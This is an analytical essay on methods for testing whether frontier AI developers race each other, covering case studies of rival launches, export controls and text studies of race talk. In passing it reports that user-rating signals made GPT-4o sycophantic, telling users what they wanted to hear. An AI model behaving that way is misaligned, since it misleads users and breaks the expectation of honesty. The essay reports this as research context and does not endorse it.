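GovAI's method works for delays because the US launch shows when the model was ready. If a developer brings a worldwide launch forward by a week, there is no such comparison unless someone recorded the original plan. But the dataset could support a narrower test of reactions, using cases where a developer has launched a model in the United States but not in the EU, and a rival then launches a comparable model in the EU. If the daily chance that the developer launches in the EU then rises, it may be responding to its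 rival, since its model is already finished. The researcher would have to rule out a regulatory decision that cleared the way for both companies. The sample would also be small, because 11 percent of 375 releases is about 41, and some of those models never reached the EU.

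## Sudden moves by rivals as natural experiments

Developers expect most of their rivals' launches and can plan around them. An unexpected launch is more informative, because plans they made beforehand can't have been a response to it. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. Nobody designed it as a test, but it affects some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study.

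A rival's move must meet three conditions to serve as a natural experiment. Other developers must not have expected it, or they will have started responding before the recorded date. Its timing must be unrelated to their own plans. If Google hurried out a model to get ahead of GPT-5, for example, researchers can't use that launch to learn what made OpenAI release GPT-5. And the move must threaten some developers more than others, because otherwise researchers can't separate its effect from the effects of other events in the same months.

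### Difference-in-differences

The standard method takes the change in an exposed group and subtracts the change in a less exposed group over the same period:

DiD = (E_after − E_before) − (L_after − L_before)

E is the average outcome in the exposed group, and L is the average in the less exposed group. Suppose a rival unexpectedly launches an excellent coding model. Developer A earns 60 percent of its revenue from coding tools, and developer B earns 10 percent. The table gives invented figures for the average time between each company's releases.

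| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90 days | 60 days | −30 days |
| Developer B | 90 days | 74 days | −16 days |
| A's change minus B's | | | −14 days |

A's interval shortened by 30 days and B's by 16, perhaps because both companies received faster chips, so the method attributes only the 14-day difference to A's greater exposure. Comparing A only with its own past would attribute all 30 days to the rival's launch. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that A's interval would have shortened by the same 16 days as B's without the launch. Researchers can't check this directly. They can check whether the two companies' intervals moved together before the launch, but a developer that releases a major model every three months provides only about four intervals a year.

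With several developers, researchers usually estimate a regression:

y_it = a_i + g_t + β·x_i·P_t + e_it

The outcome for developer i in period t is y_it. Lasting differences between developers are captured by a_i, and whatever affects all of them in the same period is captured by g_t. Exposure, x_i, must be measured with data from before the launch. P_t is 1 after the launch and 0 before it, and e_it is everything else. In the example the two exposures differ by 0.5, so β is −14/0.5 = −28 days. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the launch shortened A's interval by 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 days and B's by 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 days.

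### Why no frontier developer is untreated

That leaves 13.2 days of change common to both A and B, which the regression puts into g_t. Faster chips might explain this change. But the data would be identical if both companies had instead decided, on seeing the launch, that their rivals were closer to AGI than they had thought, and had sped up for that reason, regardless of how much they earned from coding.

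Every frontier developer learns of a rival's launch on the day it happens, so researchers have no untreated group like the one in a drug trial. They therefore can't observe what the following year would have looked like without the launch. Difference-in-differences can estimate how much more strongly developers with greater exposure reacted than the others, but not the reaction they all shared. In models where every developer wants the same prize, the shared reaction could easily be larger than that difference.

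The comparison also understates A's response if developers react to each other, as the race hypothesis predicts, and the error grows with the strength of those reactions. Suppose the launch directly shortens only A's interval, by 15 days, and A and B each match half of any change in the other's interval. A's interval ends up 20 days shorter and B's 10 days shorter. Subtracting B's change from A's gives an estimated effect of 10 days, half of A's true response. If each matched 90 percent of the other's changes, the estimate would be only a tenth of A's true response.

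A market that gets a rival's model later can serve as a partial comparison group. GovAI's data on delayed releases include models that reached the EU weeks after the United States. Until a rival's model arrives, the EU market is less exposed to it, so a researcher could compare local prices or launch dates across the two markets. This comparison wouldn't show whether the rival's model changed the speed of development, because a developer generally trains one model for all its markets.

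Researchers also have very few developers to compare. A permutation test calculates how often a result at least as large as the observed one would appear if the "exposed" label were assigned at random. With one exposed developer out of five, there are only five ways to assign the label, so the p-value can't fall below 0.20, however large the response. With three exposed out of six, there are 20 ways, and the lowest possible p-value in a one-sided test is 0.05.

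### After DeepSeek R1

R1 clearly surprised investors, but developers had more warning. More than three weeks before the release, they could have read the training cost of R1's underlying model in DeepSeek's technical report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded publicly to DeepSeek's R1 on 27 January 2025, the day chip shares crashed. He promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models" (Axios, *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*, 2025), and his post ended with "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025). Four days later OpenAI launched o3-mini. From those dates alone, this looks like a clear case of a developer speeding up because of a rival.

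But the planned launch date was public before R1 came out. OpenAI previewed o3-mini in December 2024, and Quartz reported that Altman planned to release it around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) reported that OpenAI had finished a version and would launch it in a couple of weeks. In a post that day, quoted by Windows Central (2025), Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had already tested it. OpenAI (2025) released the model two weeks later, on 31 January. If R1 changed the date at all, the change was too small to detect against a schedule as loose as "a couple of weeks".

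In December, Altman had also said that the full o3 model would follow shortly after o3-mini, but it did not come out until April. So of the two launches publicly scheduled before R1, one was on time and the other was, if anything, late. OpenAI may still have brought forward releases whose planned dates it never published. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that DeepSeek prompted one of OpenAI's earlier "code reds", internal emergencies in which staff drop other work, so the company did respond in some way.

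The o3-mini schedule also weakens the evidence from release dates. OpenAI launched the model a day after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rough calculation for 2025 counted it among the six launches that came within a week of a rival's. With o3-mini excluded, a launch was about 2.0 times as likely in such a week, down from 2.4.

American open-weight releases are a more plausible response to R1. Taboga points to OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Nemotron models, and compares them with software companies' eventual embrace of open-source programs. The evidence is weaker for Google and Nvidia, because both had begun releasing these models before R1. Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, and Nvidia was publishing Nemotron models that year too.

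OpenAI, by contrast, had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It released gpt-oss 197 days after R1, which was enough time to change its plans and develop a new model. But we can't tell from the timing whether R1 was the cause. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 all came out in between, and OpenAI could have been responding to Chinese open-weight models in general.

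R1 was far cheaper than OpenAI's o1-preview, so one might expect American developers to have cut their prices. Taboga's price lists from the two periods show no general price war among the leading models:

| Model | Period | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | January 2025 | $60 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | January 2025 | $10 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $30 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | $15 |
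| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | $25 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $50 |

These are different classes of model, and a token produced a better answer in 2026, so the price of a given level of capability may have fallen sharply. Cheaper computing could also have caused any such fall.

OpenRouter customers put little pressure on American developers at first. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of the platform's traffic in the week of R1's release and 62 percent a year later. Their share then fell to 23 percent by July 2026, although their total traffic kept growing. For these customers, a study that treated January 2025 as the moment the companies became exposed to cheap competition would therefore set the date far too early.

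Spending on computing rose after R1. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI signed infrastructure deals worth up to $1.4 trillion in the summer and autumn of 2025. A race hypothesis predicts an increase, but the expansion had already begun. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, on 21 January, the day after R1's release and six days before the market crash, so they must have prepared it before R1 was released.

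Taboga offers an explanation that doesn't involve rivalry. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox. R1 could have increased spending by showing that AI would be cheap enough for many more uses. To distinguish this from racing, a researcher would need to know whether the developers most threatened by R1 raised their spending more than those that only learned from it, but most of the companies that learned from R1 were also threatened by it.

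### After Kimi K3

Within days of Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines many tests. Google released several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga describes these launches as competitive responses. He also mentions speculation that American developers hold back finished models until a competitor gains on them, but says no public evidence confirms it.

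K3 came too late to be the reason Anthropic built Opus 5, but it could have changed the launch date. Testing this would require a dated statement of Anthropic's plans from before 16 July, the kind of evidence that exists for o3-mini.

K3 entered the index in third place, behind Anthropic's own Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic probably didn't release Opus 5 to catch up with Moonshot. But K3 did threaten Anthropic's next model down, Opus 4.8, because it performed about as well and cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was the successor to Opus 4.8, which fits a response to K3, but a new Opus was also the natural next step in Anthropic's product cycle.

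It is also doubtful that K3 surprised Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude, presumably as training material. It attributed about 3.4 million to Moonshot and said these focused on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas where K3 later had its best reported results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and the accusation remains contested.

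If the accusation is correct, Anthropic had months of warning about what Moonshot's next model would be good at. K3's abilities would also have come partly from Claude, so Anthropic's progress would have helped cause the shock. A researcher who treated K3 as an outside event would face the simultaneity problem again, because each developer's pace would depend on the other's.

The pressure from K3 also built up in stages. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it did not publish the weights until 11 days after the launch. Commey points out that users have effective access to such a large model only once they also have what they need to run it, which for 2.8 trillion parameters means a great deal of hardware. A rival that feared losing customers therefore had less to worry about in late July than if K3 had been fully available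 from the launch.

Chinese laboratories might provide a better comparison than American ones. A researcher could compare how release intervals and prices changed after K3 at Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend on selling models, and at more diversified companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The most likely problem is that a company whose shares have lost a third of their value may find it harder to raise money for computing, so Zhipu might slow down even if its managers wanted to race. The estimate would then mix the company's choices with the effects of tighter funding.

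### Google's code red and OpenAI's

Google declared a code red after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis. By December its Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of tests. A merger followed by months of work suggests faster development much more strongly than an earlier announcement would. But ChatGPT's success also showed every company how large the market was, so Google might have expanded its work on language models even if OpenAI had stopped developing its own.

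Reporters have described OpenAI's code red of December 2025 in much more detail. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Altman sent his memo to staff on 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and a delay to AI agents and advertising. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* listed agents for health and shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse among the delayed projects. In the Wall Street Journal, Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025) reported that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

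OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025), reported that the company had planned the launch for later in the month but moved it up to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. But Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said in Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI also said that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo.

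Both accounts can be largely true. OpenAI could have finished most of the work on GPT-5.2 before the code red and still have changed the launch date because of Google. In that case, competition shortened the wait before the launch.

The Verge's report also puts an upper limit on how far OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-5.2. If the original date was in December, the launch moved by at most 20 days, from the 31st to the 11th. Comparing the intervals between releases would suggest a larger change after Google released Gemini 3, because GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which is 68 days faster. With a December date, however, the planned interval was already 49 days or less, so at least 48 of the 68 days had nothing to do with the change of date.

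Counting launches in the week after a rival's launch gets both of these cases wrong. It treats o3-mini as a possible reaction, although OpenAI had announced the timing weeks earlier. It also misses GPT-5.2, which came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, even though there is a specific report that OpenAI changed the release date.

### What reports of internal decisions add

Release dates show what a company did, and a report of its original plan shows what it would otherwise have done, or at least what it intended to do. Every design in this field lacks that comparison. Such reports can also show what the company gave up. If OpenAI moved people and computing power from Sora to ChatGPT, its total effort may not have changed, even though one product arrived sooner.

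Sora is a poor control group for a difference-in-differences estimate of the code red's effect on ChatGPT. The two products share the same chips, investors and calendar, but staff added to one can come from the other. If 100 engineers move from Sora to ChatGPT, ChatGPT gains 100 and Sora loses 100, so the estimated effect is 200 engineers even though the company employs as many as before.

Internal reports can also show a change of direction that the dates don't show. According to the Journal article that Low reproduces, Altman's first priority was to make better use of "user signals", such as one-click ratings of answers, and to reach the top of a ranking based on users' preferences. Heavy use of these signals had helped make the earlier GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that problem.

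The Journal presented the decision as favouring ChatGPT's popularity over research towards AGI, although an OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two conflicted. If the Journal is right, pressure from Google sped up a consumer product and may have held back longer-term research. Most race models can't represent this because they treat speed as a single quantity. The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, but did not report that the extra time would have gone to safety testing.

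One code red is limited evidence of how a developer responds to a rival. In October 2025, a month before Gemini 3, OpenAI executives had already declared a "code orange" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's growth. Part of what looks like a response to Gemini 3 therefore began earlier. In a difference-in-differences study, this would violate the parallel trends assumption.

Code reds are also fairly common. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used them when it wanted to focus everyone on one topic. Kahn and colleagues list DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude among the reasons for earlier ones. Reporters are more likely to hear or write about a code red that follows a rival's famous launch, so the published cases may exaggerate the link between rival launches and code reds.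 A complete list of OpenAI's code reds, with their dates and the projects each one delayed, would be far more useful than another detailed account of the latest.

### Chip export controls

A rival's launch always shows other developers both that the rival has moved and what is technically possible, so it is hard to tell which of the two they are responding to. An event that changes a rival's capacity without revealing anything new to others would be a cleaner test. It could serve as the outside variable needed to estimate the slope of a reaction function, provided it affects other developers only through the rival's pace.

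US export controls, and their reversals, might be used to study how American developers respond to a change in their Chinese rivals' capacity. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and it reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200.

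The best outcome to measure would be the computing power that each American developer puts into research, with release intervals and capital spending as poorer substitutes. If American developers race against Chinese ones, they should ease off after a restriction and speed up after a reversal. The study would compare American developers that are more exposed to Chinese competition with those that are less exposed. Taboga argues that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need legal guarantees that a downloaded model can't provide, so a developer that sells mainly to them is less exposed than one that sells cheap access to programmers.

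The most likely violation is that export controls also change American developers' own supply of chips. Suppose a restriction slows Chinese developers by 10 units and the true slope is 0.3, so American developers slow by 3 in response. If Nvidia sells some of the restricted chips to American companies instead, and this raises their pace by 2, their pace falls by only 1 overall and the estimated slope is 0.1. If the extra chips raise their pace by 4, American developers speed up by 1 overall. The estimated slope is then −0.1, which makes it look as if they race harder when their rivals are weaker.

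Reversals don't remove this bias, because allowing sales to China can reduce the American supply just as restricting them can increase it. They do help rule out slow trends, since a steady rise in investment can't explain why American developers slowed after a restriction and sped up after a reversal. Timing remains a problem because governments may tighten controls when they think China is catching up, which is also when American developers would feel the most pressure.

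A different study could examine how Chinese developers respond to being held back by the chip controls. It would measure their release intervals and how much capability they get from a given amount of computing power. The natural comparison is between Chinese developers that had large stocks of chips before the controls and those that didn't. European open-weight developers could serve as a second comparison group, since the controls do not restrict them.

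DeepSeek's R1 shows why studies should measure effort as well as release dates. Taboga cites technical commentary that credits the model's low cost partly to engineering ingenuity under export controls. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing cost of its reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model improved by trial and error, at about $294,000, excluding the much more expensive underlying model. A company with fewer chips may try harder and still move more slowly, and a researcher who measured only its release dates would then mistake a loss of capacity for a loss of effort.

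For Chinese developers, the most likely violation is state support. Taboga describes government-guided investment funds, public computing facilities and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing power. If officials responded to the controls by increasing that support and directing it to the companies with the fewest chips, the gap between the exposed and less exposed groups would shrink. A researcher would then estimate the combined effect of American restrictions and Chinese subsidies. Stockpiling is another problem, because a developer that buys chips before a rule takes effect may not run short until a year or more later.

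### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected one developer rather than all of a country's developers. Fable 5 was also one of the strongest models available. When K3 came out a month later, Fable 5 still ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index and led a test of long office tasks.

A study could measure whether rivals launched earlier than planned, cut prices to attract Fable 5's customers or added computing capacity to serve them while those customers lacked normal access to the model. Developers that sell expensive models for difficult work, such as OpenAI, would be more exposed than developers with much cheaper models. At July's prices, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 cost $6 and $4.40 per million output tokens, about a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

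Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was also a close substitute. If most customers moved to that model, rivals would have gained little business from the suspension, and a weak response from them would be little evidence of whether they race.

The most likely violation is government action that affected several developers at once. In June 2026, according to The Information, Altman told staff that OpenAI was staggering the release of GPT-5.6 because the federal government had asked it to. Officials were to approve access customer by customer, and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI, the most exposed rival, therefore couldn't freely choose its launch date in the month of the suspension. If similar concerns about powerful models lay behind both events, they reflected a common shock, and a researcher could mistake OpenAI's caution for a response to Anthropic.

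Suspending a service also differs from losing capability, because customers may lose access while the developer keeps the model and continues its research. A rival that wants those customers has a reason to hurry, but one racing to AGI has little reason to change its plans, especially if it expects the service to return soon. If rivals cut prices or rushed out products, that would be evidence only of a commercial race.

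Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions after the K3 launch would be a poor substitute for this experiment. The pause also limited customers' access to a strong model, but it happened because the model was popular, so its timing was closely tied to the competitive threat. Rivals would have been under unusual pressure just when the pause appeared to relieve it.

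## What company and government statements can show

OpenAI's code red memos show how its leaders talk to their own staff about a rival. Few such documents become public, but developers and governments publish a lot of other text. Executives speak to investors on quarterly earnings calls, companies answer government requests for comment, and witnesses testify at hearings. These records go back years and cover states, private companies and listed companies.

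A researcher can count how often people describe AI as a race, then check whether spending or behaviour changes afterwards. The main obstacle is that speakers usually want something from their audience, so a company that starts talking about China may have changed its beliefs or only started lobbying.

### How text becomes a measurement

The researcher first collects a corpus, the set of documents to study, and defines categories. "Race talk", for example, might mean any passage that describes AI development as a contest one side can win. The researcher then codes the passages, assigning each one to a category.

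A word list is the easiest way to code statements, but it makes obvious mistakes. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) quotes two senators from 2023 hearings on AI. Cory Booker asked when people would choose to be born if they couldn't control their race or gender. A list containing the word "race" would wrongly count his remark. It would also miss Richard Blumenthal's description of a race, in which he compared AI development to a gold rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold.

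Human readers would get both right, though they are slow and often disagree. Language models can read 100,000 documents, but their answers may change with the wording of the instructions. They may also use hindsight, for example by reading hostility into an ambiguous statement from 2018 because they have learned that US–China relations soured that year.

Researchers check agreement by having two coders read the same passages. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

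κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder labels 100 of 1,000 passages as race talk, and they agree on 900 passages overall. Then p_o is 0.9, p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Although the coders agree on 90 percent of all passages, only 50 of the 100 that each labelled as race talk are the same.

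Two coders can also share a mistake, so the researcher needs error rates from a carefully checked sample. If p is the true share of race talk, s the share of it that the coder catches, and f the share of other passages that the coder wrongly flags, then

observed share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

With p at 5 percent, s at 80 percent and f at 5 percent, the observed share is 4 + 4.75 = 8.75 percent, and more than half the flagged passages are mistakes. A researcher who knows s and f can still recover p. But if f rises to 7 percent in a later year, perhaps because the vocabulary of AI has changed, a correction that still uses 5 percent gives 7.5 percent for p. Race talk then appears to have grown by half, although its true share is still 5 percent.

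### More race talk without any change of mind

Even if every statement is coded correctly, the results can mislead when the mix of documents changes. Suppose that race talk occurs at 60 percent of congressional hearings on China and 10 percent of other hearings on AI. If a larger share of the hearings in the second year are on China, the overall rate of race talk will rise even though nobody has changed position.

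| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings on China | 20 | 60 |
| Other hearings on AI | 80 | 80 |
| China hearings with race talk | 12 | 36 |
| Other hearings with race talk | 8 | 8 |
| All hearings with race talk | 20 | 44 |
| Share of all hearings | 20% | 31% |

The count more than doubles, and dividing by the number of hearings removes only part of the increase. Holding the mix of hearings at its year 1 level removes all of it, since the rate is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 percent in both years. Following the same speakers at the same kind of hearing would be better still. But Congress may have scheduled more hearings on China because its members had become more worried, and a fixed mix would hide that.

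*Mainframes*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, provides an early baseline. CSET searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, so the count alone would be misleading.

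CSET also recorded whether each article used the language to explain the world, to argue for a change, or to criticise the idea of a race. Most used it to explain. An article that rejects the phrase "arms race" still counts as using it, so the total doesn't measure belief in a race. In the United States, the people who most often used the language to argue for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Such arguments were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters, so adding more articles from Defense One would have made the whole corpus look more hawkish.

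### Do companies that talk about AI invest in it?

*AI washing* means exaggerating one's investment in AI. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) looks for it by comparing the earnings-call statements of 721 listed American companies with their hiring from 2016 to mid-2024.

Li measured talk using managers' prepared remarks. An algorithm found the 100 terms that speakers used most similarly to "AI" in each year, and ChatGPT answered questions about each passage that contained them. Li kept only passages about current, in-house AI investment that needed skilled staff. The talk score gives more weight to terms closer to "AI" and adjusts for the length of the remarks. The hiring measure is the share of a company's positions whose descriptions mention AI, according to employees' online profiles. As a check, Li tested whether each measure predicted AI patents, and found that hiring did but talk didn't.

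The main regression is

H_it = Σ_h β_h·T_i,t−h + γX_it + a_i + g_jt + e_it

H is AI hiring by company i in quarter t, T is its AI talk in each of the previous eight quarters, and X is a set of company characteristics. As in the regression for rival launches, a_i captures lasting differences between companies, so the regression compares each company with itself at other times. Here g_jt is a separate term for each industry in each quarter.

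The result depends on whether a_i is included. Without it, the eight estimates add up to 0.67, so a company that talked about AI one standard deviation more than others for two years had about 0.67 standard deviations more AI staff. With a_i, they add up to 0.002. Large, well-funded companies both talk and hire more, but a company that starts talking more about AI doesn't go on to hire more. Talk was more informative before 2019, when Li's estimates with a_i included add up to 0.33, compared with 0.05 afterwards.

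Li also used the launch of ChatGPT to test motive, with a difference-in-differences comparison between companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price and companies where it depended least. After the launch, talk rose by 0.88 standard deviations more in the first group, while hiring rose by a statistically insignificant 0.035. Executives with the most to gain from a higher share price therefore increased their talk without a matching increase in hiring.

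Li left out information and technology companies, so the sample contains no frontier developers. Hiring is also only a partial measure of investment, since a company can buy computing power without hiring anyone. The study shows that at companies that use AI, talk about AI can increase greatly without hiring to support it. It doesn't test whether executives' remarks about rivals are equally unsupported by action.

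### Exaggeration or silence under pressure

*Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) examines how rivals' advances in AI affect what a company says about its own AI work. The company might exaggerate that work to look equally advanced, or it might say less because anything it discloses could help its rivals. Ju tested which effect is stronger using 26,333 annual observations of 3,862 listed American companies between 2011 and 2023.

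The measure of pressure is

P_i = ln(1 + Σ_j w_ij·G_j / G_i)

G is a company's accumulated research spending, with older spending discounted by 15 percent a year, and w_ij is how closely the markets of companies i and j overlap. To measure exaggeration, Ju sorted each company and its peers into ten ranks by how much AI investment they described in their annual reports, and again by the share of their employees with AI skills on LinkedIn. The score is the first rank minus the second, so a company in the eighth rank for described investment and the third for staff scores +5, which suggests exaggeration. A negative score suggests that the company is keeping quiet about its AI investment.

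Ju checked this score in three ways. Shares in the highest-scoring companies later did worse than shares in the lowest-scoring ones. Among companies with positive scores, lawsuits over false AI claims were concentrated in the top fifth. Financial analysts also made larger errors, and disagreed more, about companies with very high or very low scores. The lawsuits are the most direct check because they concern the same behaviour as the score.

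An increase of one standard deviation in pressure was associated with an exaggeration score 0.78 ranks higher, about 15 percent of the score's standard deviation. Ju found a relationship in the same direction when measuring talk from earnings calls and when measuring investment from patents.

The formula for pressure could produce some of this by itself. Suppose a company's research stock is 10 and its rivals' weighted total is 60. Pressure is ln 7, or 1.95. It rises to ln 13, or 2.56, if the rivals double their research, but also if the company's own stock halves. A company in decline may have few AI staff, so ordinary claims about AI would look exaggerated. In a separate regression, however, companies under more pressure had more AI staff, which counts against this explanation.

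To isolate pressure from rivals, Ju used the research tax credits that many American states give. The outside variable is the weighted research stock of rivals based in states with credits, excluding the company's own state. Exaggeration again rose with the pressure this variable predicts. But the variable includes all of those rivals' research, not just the part the credits paid for, so a technical advance that led the rivals to spend more and everyone to talk more about AI would create the same pattern. Ju compared companies within the same industry and year, which removes shocks common to the industry but not those that affect only some of its companies.

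The regression for AI staff comes close to estimating a reaction function, since it tests whether a company invests more in AI when its rivals have done more research. Ju finds that companies do, but uses an ordinary regression, which a common shock can easily bias. Ju also calculates that disclosure rose by 134 percent of a standard deviation and investment by 48 percent. The disclosure figure is hard to believe because an effect that large in more than 26,000 observations should have a t-statistic far above the reported 2.99. The calculation may mix variables on different scales. The main result uses ranks and doesn't depend on this calculation.

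### Optimism and capital spending

The third company study includes two frontier developers. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, covers earnings calls by listed American companies from 2012 to the third quarter of 2025. (Huiyu Li, the co-author, is not the Boyuan Li who wrote *AI Washing*.) For each call, Kalyani and Li took the sentences that mention AI, subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive ones, and divided the result by the number of sentences in the call. They counted a company as "AI-positive" in a quarter if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for the whole period.

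The share of companies that were AI-positive rose from almost zero in 2016 to nearly a quarter in late 2025. In the first three quarters of 2025, these companies' investment grew about 25 percentage points faster than that of other companies. In 2023 their investment had grown more slowly.

Kalyani and Li compare groups of companies without trying to identify a cause. A company that has just committed billions to data centres has good reason to speak positively about AI, so the spending may explain the optimism. The largest 1 percent of companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points that the AI-positive group added to growth in physical investment, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other AI-positive companies barely raised their investment, which is why the result is compatible with Li's, which gives every company equal weight and leaves out the technology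 sector.

On calls with investors, Alphabet and Amazon attributed their spending to customer demand. Amazon alone spent $34.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. These explanations are weak evidence against a pure race between developers. Investors want to hear that someone will pay for the data centres, so an executive building them mainly out of fear of a rival would probably also talk about demand.

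### When American and Chinese views changed

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, is the largest text study of the two governments' rivalry. It used Google's Gemini to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other. American language became adversarial in March 2018 and stayed that way, and Chinese language did the same in May 2019.

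They then tested which earlier statements helped predict later Chinese hostility. Confrontational American statements did, but China's descriptions of its own nationalism, capabilities and interests didn't. This is consistent with Beijing reacting to Washington, although the American statements didn't necessarily cause the hostility. The United States announced tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018, then raised tariffs and restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019. Beijing may have been responding to these measures rather than to the rhetoric that accompanied them.

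The study also measures rivalry in general. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could raise the hostility score while AI policy in both countries stayed the same, so the result can't show when an AI race began.

Leach studied AI directly but on a much smaller scale, using 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach coded passages of one to six lines by hand and identified three common beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies build technology that serves American values and interests.

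The last of these, which Leach calls AI nationalism, includes some talk of a race. William Dally of Nvidia, for example, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area." Inevitability also matters for racing, because a legislator who believes nobody can stop has little reason to ask one company to slow down. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't expect a pause to happen.

This method preserves context that a word count would lose, but the study gives no figures for how common each theme was and reports no test of agreement with a second coder. Leach also set out to look for industry influence. The subcommittee chose the witnesses, so the prominence of industry views partly reflects whom it invited.

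| Study | Text | What it measures | Does it measure AI racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Earnings calls, 2016–24 | Whether AI talk predicts AI hiring | No |
| Ju | Annual reports, 2011–23 | Claims and AI staff when rivals do more research | Partly, but across ordinary companies |
| Kalyani and Li | Earnings calls, 2012–25 | Optimism about AI and investment | No |
| CSET | News articles, 2012–19 | Descriptions of AI as a contest | Only talk about racing |
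| *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* | American and Chinese documents, 2001–25 | How each side describes the other | No, it measures wider rivalry |
| Leach | Senate hearings, 2023–24 | Shared beliefs about AI | Only talk, and only in part |

None of them tests whether a frontier developer sped up or took less care because of a rival.

### What speakers have to gain

Developers have at least three reasons to misstate how much they are racing. One is to avoid regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes officials and companies arguing that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. OpenAI, for instance, warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, argued that America should beat China by innovating, without European-style rules. According to Transformer's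 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. One proposal was to relax copyright restrictions on training data, which would help OpenAI whether or not China was racing.

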